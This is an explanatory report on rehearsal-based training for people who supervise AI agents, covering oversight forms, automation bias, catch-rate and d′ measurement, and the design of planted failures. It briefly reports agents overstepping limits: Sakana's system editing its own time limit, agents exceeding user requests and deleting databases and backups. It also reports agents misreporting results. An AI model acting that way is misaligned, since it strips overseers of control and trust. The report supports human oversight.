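# Training and testing the human supervisors of autonomous AI agents through simulated emergencies

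## What supervisors of AI agents do, and why rehearsal is proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to pursue a goal, using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. When asked to fix a bug or work through a folder of invoices, it makes a plan, carries it out, changes it when it meets an obstacle and reports back. The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and stopping the agent's mistakes, and may be a software developer, a scientist or a clerk who approves payments. Serious mistakes tend to be rare and to look plausible, and in recent experiments untrained supervisors missed most of them. One proposed remedy is to train supervisors much as airlines train pilots, with simulated emergencies that they handle themselves and then review.

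Older automation mostly follows a fixed procedure, while an agent also chooses the procedure. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and the surrounding software executes them in files, databases and outside services. The model can misread the goal, and the execution can depart from the plan. Passi and Singh give an example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system meant to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

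### Four forms of supervision

Steering takes place before the agent starts. The supervisor decides which folders the agent may open, how much computing time it may use and which actions need permission, and may also work through the plan with it. Once the agent is running, it can stop at set points and show an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The supervisor can also read the log in real time and pause the agent if something looks wrong. Auditing comes afterwards, when the supervisor checks the result and the record of how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh treat approval as part of real-time monitoring, but it helps to distinguish the two for training, because a supervisor watching the log has to notice without a prompt that there is a decision to make.

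How people divide their effort among these is a separate matter. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. Much of their supervision happened before the agent did anything. They maintained files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, argued with it over the design and cut large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. (Some simply left the default settings alone.)

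Most people never looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, and the few who did only glanced at it. They inferred trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and that it worked better to stop, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people did not watch because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. That explanation would not apply to an agent that works for hours.

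In the interviews, the developers talked mostly about reviewing the agent's work after the run, and they described taking shortcuts. They skimmed, read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent because they had little else to go on. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code looked legitimate. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code there is to read. But if an agent misunderstands the job, the tests it writes can easily contain the same mistake. The interviews also recorded only what the 17 participants said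 they did, so nobody knows how many mistakes they missed.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Staff examine the outputs and logs after each run rather than watching continuously. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team discovered the substitution only when it went through the agent's steps.

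In a second case, an agent passes data between Python, which numbers the items in a list from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. The agent doesn't adjust for the difference, so every label in a video of a walking fly shifts by one frame. The code runs without an error and the plot still looks reasonable, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

Both are silent failures, meaning mistakes that set off no alarm and pass the checks in place. The lead researcher relied on knowing what to look for. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the two traces and checked that they moved in opposite phase before trusting anything built on them. This check would not have revealed the one-frame shift, because the traces can still alternate after it. A supervisor who did not know how flies walk could not have interpreted the plot at all, so any training for supervisors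 has to build on knowledge of the work itself.

### Why the work is hard

Agents produce more than people can comfortably read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a raw log of 7,230 words. The supervisor also starts out unfamiliar with the material. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted a very small change, something like a font size, and spent a good while working out code that was effectively someone else's. Each time the agent fixes one fault, the reviewer has to read everything again in case it altered something else.

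When failures are rare, supervisors can also become complacent, checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, like a driver who stops glancing over the shoulder because the blind-spot light has always been right. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to having several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People who hand a job to an agent so they can work on another are usually in a similar position. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, as when a traveller believes an app that shows a train as delayed while the train stands at the platform.

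This leads to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a driver reverses into a low post because the parking sensor didn't beep. A commission error is following or approving a wrong recommendation or action. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who follow their satellite navigation into rivers. Supervisors who watch a log mainly risk omission errors, while those who answer approval prompts mainly risk commission errors, so practice at one task may not help much with the other.

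Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulator experiment with 80 students, designed to provoke both kinds of error. Half flew with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very good but not infallible. A commission error meant following a wrong prompt from the aid when instruments known to be right contradicted it.

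Such warnings do not eliminate the problem. The Straits Times also reports an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

### Bainbridge's argument

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails.

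Her reasoning starts with the designer, who automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, while one who has spent years only monitoring may make it swing back and forth around the target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching cannot replace learning by acting and seeing the result. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone just summoned by an alarm has had no chance to do this. The operator also needs to be better than average at that point, because something unusual is happening.

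Monitoring does not keep people in practice, and people do it poorly. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Supervisors of agents may face a similar loss of working knowledge, though the loss of manual touch has no close counterpart in reviewing code or invoices. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Thirteen of the 17 developers in the interviews had at least seven years of programming experience, most of which they must have gained without agents. People who learn the work with an agent's help may never gain as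 much working knowledge.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that was impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. She noted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She also warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. That objection applies to live drills (unannounced tests during a supervisor's real work, with the harmful effect disabled), but less to announced practice in a separate setting.

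She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Passi and Singh similarly observe that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Engineers have kept returning to the paper, and a later journal article, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, revisited it.

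### The proposal

Rehearsal applies Bainbridge's simulator practice to the supervision of agents. Suppose a supervisor oversees an agent that tidies a customer database. A trainer builds a copy of the workplace with invented customers and deliberately plants a failure in it. The agent asks permission to delete inactive accounts, but its filter also catches customers who order once a year. The supervisor knows this is a practice session but not whether, or where, the agent will go wrong. She reads the approval prompt and allows or refuses the action. If she allows it, the accounts disappear from the simulated database, complaints arrive, and she has to work out what happened and restore the records. Immediately afterwards, she and the trainer hold a debrief, a structured review of what she intended, what happened, why, and what she would do next time. The debrief is blame-free, so she is not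 punished for honest mistakes she discloses there. Some days later she does another session with a different failure, or with none, so that she doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Rehearsing simulated emergencies is a method borrowed from aviation, medicine, process control, military training and security. For some failures, an automatic check or a clearer display may help more than practice.

There is little direct evidence that rehearsal works for supervisors of AI agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues and Passi and Singh describe how supervision is currently done, but neither team tested a way of training people for it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, observed that trainers have plenty of material for human teams but none explicitly devoted to teams of humans and AI. It recommended adapting the established methods and then testing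 each one in the new setting. It also called for practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI, which is close to what rehearsal offers. None of these works reports a controlled trial of repeated rehearsal with debriefs for people who supervise agents, though one may have been published since the 2022 review. For now, the case for rehearsal rests largely on evidence from other professions and on how closely their work resembles supervising agents.

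### What European law requires

Organisations in the European Union also have a legal reason to be interested. The EU AI Act of 2024 attaches duties to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers certain listed uses and some AI built into regulated products. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk, so much everyday coding work will fall outside this category.

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 sets a general duty for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the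 necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 mentions those three qualifications only in a narrow rule on remote biometric identification, under which two such people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14, though not Article 26, for some AI in regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well.

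The Omnibus also relaxed a broader duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support that literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 keeps the stricter standard for supervisors of high-risk systems, but it does not prescribe a test that employers could use to show that a supervisor meets it.

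## Measuring what supervisors catch before any training

A training programme for supervisors starts with a baseline, a measurement of how well they catch an agent's mistakes before training. If people stop seven mistakes out of ten at the end of a course, the trainer can't tell without a baseline whether they would have done the same at the start. The baseline also helps the trainer decide what to teach, since a person who approves prompts unread has a different problem from one who reads every line and still can't see what is wrong. Supervisors' own ratings of their skill can't replace this measurement. In two recent experiments, programmers who had just missed a mistake were about as confident as those who had found one.

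### Catch rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

The trainer deliberately puts mistakes into the agent's work, and the catch rate is the share of these planted failures that the supervisor stops. A supervisor can reach 100% by stopping every action, so the trainer also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions that the supervisor stops.

A supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors they catch, because it also depends on how common errors are. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 employees of a large technology firm the finished work of a web-browsing agent, half of it wrong. With the agent's standard display, the employees judged 73% of the results correctly. Someone who approved every result would catch no errors, yet would score 50% on that test and 99.9% in a workplace where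 one result in a thousand is wrong.

Psychologists combine the two rates in the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. In the model behind the formula, every action arouses some suspicion in the supervisor, failures arouse more on average than sound actions do, and the supervisor stops any action that arouses more than a personal threshold. The index, d′, is the distance between the two averages. When it is zero, the supervisor stops failures no more often than sound actions. A more cautious supervisor has a lower threshold and so stops more of both, but d′ stays the same if suspicion varies equally for both kinds of action.

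Take two hypothetical supervisors who each judge 100 actions, ten of them planted failures. Supervisor A stops 8 of the 10 failures and 30 of the 90 sound actions. That makes a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 33%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.43), or about 1.3. Supervisor B stops 6 of the 10 failures and only 2 of the 90 sound actions, so d′ = 0.25 − (−2.01), or about 2.3. B is much better at telling good actions from bad ones, despite catching fewer failures. (A rate of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite z. A common fix is to add half an action to each count and one to each total.)

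Which of them to put in charge still depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A catches two more failures than B but makes 28 more needless stops. A is therefore the better choice if one missed failure does more harm than 14 needless stops, as a deleted customer database probably would and a misaligned heading probably wouldn't. The balance also shifts toward B as failures become rarer. If five actions in 5,000 were failures and both people kept to the same rates, A would catch one more failure than B and wrongly stop about 1,550 more sound actions.

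The two also need different training. B could probably catch 8 failures in 10 by being more cautious, but would then stop about 7 of the 90 sound actions. A is already cautious and has to learn to tell failures from sound actions.

### Taking the baseline

The trainer first decides which form of supervision to test, because people who are careful at one may be careless at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that hold secrets. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, but the difference is not reliable. These are self-reports, and approving a harmless action without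 close review is not a mistake, but the results are reason enough to test supervisors separately on approval prompts and finished work.

The trainer then assembles the test material, a series of mostly sound actions typical of the supervisor's work, and decides in advance which ones a competent person ought to stop. This decision can be difficult. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry watch a simulated assistant handle a day of email and travel. The participants had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them.

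Participants stopped 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the other eleven. That implies a false alarm rate of about 6% and a d′ of about 1.8 for the group as a whole. But approval of the unrequested actions ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's trip to 88% for a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. If a supervisor and a trainer can disagree in good faith about whether an action is wrong, a "miss" may only be a difference of taste, so the action is better left out of a baseline.

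The supervisor then works through the material in a simulated workplace, as in a rehearsal, without knowing how many failures to expect. The trainer makes no comment until the end, because learning of one failure can change how closely a person looks at the next item. Besides each verdict, the trainer records how long she took, what she opened or ran, how confident she was and why she stopped an action. Her reasons matter because someone who refuses all deletions will stop a bad one without noticing anything wrong with it.

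Even a careful baseline will probably overstate how well people catch failures in real work. One failure in ten actions is far more than a reliable agent would produce, and people watch less closely when failures are rare. Ten planted failures can reveal a serious weakness, but they are too few to rank two people with similar catch rates.

### Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, includes a much larger experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because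 only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, but after 50 or more prompts, that fell to about 5%.

With so many people, chance can hardly explain the low overall figure. The decline is harder to interpret. People don't forget what a dangerous command looks like in an afternoon, so the natural reading is that they stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, calls this approval fatigue. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and the announcement doesn't compare the two groups in other respects. Fatigue also doesn't explain why about five in six testers approved the command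 when it appeared among the early prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with its automatic reviewer as the default, and poor performance by human reviewers supported that decision. The testers were working on someone else's project and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated would, if anything, have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results describe the group and can't be used to tell a good supervisor from a poor one.

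A more basic gap is the missing false alarm rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the testers refused. If they refused 3%, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning that they had some ability, though not much, to tell ordinary prompts from the others. If they refused 13.6%, d′ would be zero, and the 143 refusals would be no better than random clicking. The catch rate is low either way, but the two cases call for different training.

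Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a faultless reviewer would approve 99.9%, so the 97% approval rate can't be used to work out how many dangerous actions get through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The rejection rate for plans shows that users do object when they have something they can assess, although they also reject plans for reasons of preference unrelated to danger.

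Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. A baseline made up only of approval prompts would therefore test these users on something they have largely stopped doing.

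### Reviewing finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

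The researchers controlled the agent's output. In each round, one function was correct. Another had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The third had a visible defect, which failed the checks and triggered a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

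Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). This measure is stricter than the catch rate because participants had to fix the defect as well as spot it. In four other tasks, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first-round results barely lowered these ratings. Time spent was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though finding a defect itself takes time.

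Experience with agents brought no measurable benefit, but skill in Python did. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Which defect people faced mattered at least as much. Nine of 12 people resolved a defect in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. Using the billing defect in the first test and the timetable defect in the last would therefore make training look harmful.

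The gain between rounds is encouraging for rehearsal, because practice followed by results is a simple form of it. People did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, so they seem to have checked more effectively. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between tasks, but Dissanayake and colleagues caution that it may reflect learning, which tasks were used or when they came in the session. Every participant saw the results, so there is no comparison group without feedback. The study also gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often wary participants changed code that was already right.

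Participants seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups did not face the same mix of tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If it holds up, a baseline that plants failures back to back will overstate how often people catch them in a long run of good work.

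*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on false alarms in this kind of work. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's result. In the study, 86 programmers judged assertions written by a language model, about half of which were wrong. They recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of about 26%. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and programming experience did not predict accuracy.

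| Study | What people judged | Share of failures | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval prompts for coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Yan | Approval prompts for everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | About 1.8 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with silent defects | 2 of 6, plus 2 visible | 39% found and repaired | Not reported | Unknown |
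| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions about code | About half | 49.0% | 26.1% | About 0.6 |

The tasks and the people differed too much for the catch rates to be ranked. Comparing the two rows with a known d′ is more useful. Yan's participants caught only a somewhat larger share of errors than the programmers did, but they were far less likely to reject sound work. Teaching the programmers to be more suspicious would have made them reject even more correct assertions.

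### Why supervisors miss things

A supervisor may miss a fault for at least three reasons: she didn't look, she didn't know what to look for, or the screen didn't show the evidence. The trainer can often tell which by returning to the item after the test and telling her that it contains a fault. If she finds it within seconds, she probably hadn't looked. If she can't find it, the trainer can show the same screen to an expert. If the expert can't find it either, the screen is more likely to be the problem.

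The obvious explanation for the decline in Anthropic's experiment is that people weren't looking. This was less common among the 36 programmers, who relied on the required checks alone in six of the 43 tasks they got wrong. Telling people about the danger may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents. Reducing the number of prompts seems more promising, as does practice in which supervisors have to clean up the consequences of their own careless approvals.

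More of the programmers' misses came from not knowing what to look for. In 23 of the 43 tasks they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. Lack of effort may explain some of this, since one participant admitted that the tasks felt low-stakes. In five more tasks they tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there, and in another five their tests exposed the defect but they misread the output. These programmers need to learn how this kind of work goes wrong and how to devise a test that would reveal it, and telling them to pay attention would achieve little. For the billing function, such a test would be to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total is zero.

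Sometimes even an attentive, knowledgeable supervisor can miss a problem because the screen doesn't show the evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Logs of finished work can also hide problems, because they record what an agent did but not what it left out. In another of their small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people ask an agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and in most of the failed attempts the agent never scrolled to the recipes under the appetiser heading. Training can teach supervisors to refuse unclear commands or to open the script or website themselves, but if the evidence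 is missing every time, it is better to change what the screen shows.

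## Choosing which failures to rehearse and writing the scenarios

Once the baseline shows what supervisors miss, the trainer has to decide which failures to rehearse. Experiments with a simulated spacecraft suggest that people who see one function fail become warier of that function but go on trusting the rest. A training programme should therefore include a failure of every function that supervisors rely on.

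### The spacecraft experiments

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran these experiments on engineering students. The students watched over a life-support system that kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature in a cabin within set limits. It ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had two small chores, one of which was to write down a reading every minute.

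Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following instructions. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults without a diagnostic aid. On another day they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid worked perfectly through ten practice faults for half of the students, but raised no alarm at two of the ten for the others. The second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute block.

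The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. Eight of the ten students (80%) who had only received the warning missed that fault, compared with two of the eleven (18%) who had experienced missed alarms during practice. The groups were tiny, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

The aid also raised no alarm at the thirteenth fault, but by then the gap had closed, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group missing it. The most likely explanation is that the warned students had learned from the tenth fault what the others had learned in practice. The training therefore gave no lasting advantage, but it spared people the first mistake, which matters a good deal if an agent's first serious failure is to delete the customer database.

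At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, which no student had encountered during practice. Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Practice with missed alarms had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The practised students looked at more readings while everything seemed quiet, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Thorough checking did help. During the first nine faults, the students who later caught the false diagnosis looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

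Two years earlier, Manzey's group had run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave students false diagnoses during practice instead of missing alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they looked at the system no more often when the aid was silent. Because the second result came from an exploratory analysis, the group went on to test the idea directly.

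Earlier research doesn't all agree. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust did spread from one function to another. Covering every function is still safer for a trainer, because it wastes only some time if distrust spreads, and skipping functions may leave supervisors unprepared if it doesn't.

### How many failures, and when

A single failure can change how people behave. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis, much as an agent acts once a supervisor approves an action. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail earlier followed this last diagnosis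 (about 5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (about 20%).

The early failure also had a longer effect on checking than on trust. In the longer sessions, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high throughout. They opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who hadn't seen a failure, and took no measurably longer to decide. A supervisor may not need to distrust an agent to keep checking it.

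The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, five or twenty, made no significant difference. But only 11 students followed the false diagnosis, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Among students who had seen an early failure, none made the mistake after five correct diagnoses and two of 22 did after twenty. That could be the beginning of a decline, or chance. The experiment compared one early failure with none, so it doesn't show whether three would work better than one.

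Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) give a fuller account of the same experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real work, while experimenters have to compress them into a couple of hours in the laboratory.

The students' mistakes are useful to scenario writers. Six of the 11 students hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them but still followed the false diagnosis. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that point to ask what the students had seen, four of these five couldn't recall the readings correctly. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it. A trainer who records only which files a supervisor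 opened would wrongly conclude that all five had checked carefully.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices.

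The review's claim is consistent with the spacecraft experiments if "prevent" means eliminating errors rather than reducing them. The experiments support what the review says about instructions, since every student was warned and most of those who got only the warning missed the first fault that occurred without an alarm. They also suggest why simple practice might fail, because students who hadn't seen the aid fail came to trust it more as it kept working. Practising with failures did reduce errors, but 18% of the students who did so still missed a fault without an alarm in one experiment, and about 5% still followed a false diagnosis in the other. Manzey evidently saw no contradiction, because Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest that training should include experience of failures.

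It is uncertain how much of the reduction would carry over outside the laboratory, because the researchers tested students within hours, on the same simulator and with the same kind of failure they had just encountered. An organisation that relies on a single supervisor to stop an agent from making an irreversible deletion should expect her to miss some failures even after good training, and should have another safeguard.

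### From functions and incidents to a list of failures

The trainer first lists what the supervisor relies on the agent to do, then finds at least one failure for each item. For an agent that tidies cloud storage, the list might look like this.

| What the agent does | A failure to plant | Where the supervisor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the account | It reads only the first page of a long file list and reports that it has covered everything | The number of files in the storage browser |
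| Judges which files nobody needs | It treats the only working backup as out of date | The size of the newer backups |
| Describes the action in the approval prompt | It describes the files as temporary, but the command also matches invoices | The full list of files behind the prompt |
| Asks before deleting | It deletes a folder without asking | A deletion in the log with no prompt before it |
| Reports the result | It claims to have freed 900 GB when half of the deletions failed | The account's total size |

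A supervisor who practised only on approval prompts would never encounter a failure in which the agent acts without asking. The list of failures to rehearse is partly guesswork, though. In the spacecraft, anyone could tell the alarm and the diagnosis apart as features. The boundaries are less obvious in a language-model agent, and a supervisor who has seen one bad deletion may conclude that the agent is careless with backups, or with large files. The trainer can find out what supervisors concluded from a planted failure by asking what they now intend to check.

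Records of real failures provide material for the list. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases and sorts them into 12 types, though an incident can belong to more than one. In the most common type, with 261 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user had asked for. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Many of the 695 involve chatbots, so the 242 in which the system took the lead and acted largely on its own will be more useful to a trainer.

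Several of these resemble the storage example. One agent, asked to tidy a desktop, removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Another was clearing one project's cache and wiped an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe what people reported publicly and can't show how often each type happens. Failures that an organisation caught internally, or that nobody noticed, rarely reach a database. This is a serious gap for training, because supervisors most need to practise on silent failures. The trainer should therefore add the organisation's own near misses and whatever supervisors missed in the baseline.

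Wang and colleagues also found that how an agent failed often depended less on the model's competence than on how people had set up the agent, including how much it did between human decisions. A scenario should therefore copy the permissions and approval settings that the supervisor works with. Otherwise, supervisors may practise answering prompts that never appear in the real system.

Some incidents are unsuitable for rehearsal because nobody could have stopped them once they began. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, together with its backups, in about nine seconds. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains. Practice at watching the log wouldn't have helped, but narrower permissions might have, and a supervisor could rehearse setting those before the agent starts.

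The trainer then ranks the remaining failures by how much harm they do and how hard they are to notice. A simple way is to score each failure from 1 to 3 on both and multiply the two scores. Deleting the only backup gets 3 for harm and 3 for difficulty, which makes 9. An agent that crashes halfway through a clean-up might get 2 for harm but only 1 for difficulty, because everyone notices. These scores are crude, and a failure that nobody can undo should go near the top whatever its score.

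In the process-control experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants got used to a faultless aid, which then either stopped giving advice or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than losing the aid did. This suggests spending more rehearsal time on agents that continue confidently in the wrong direction than on agents that stop working.

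Failures that take effort to check also deserve more rehearsal time. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that people checked simple faults almost completely. They checked less thoroughly when they had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded, especially if their aid normally carried out the repairs. A corrupted backup is similarly hard to check, because it looks normal until someone tries to restore from it.

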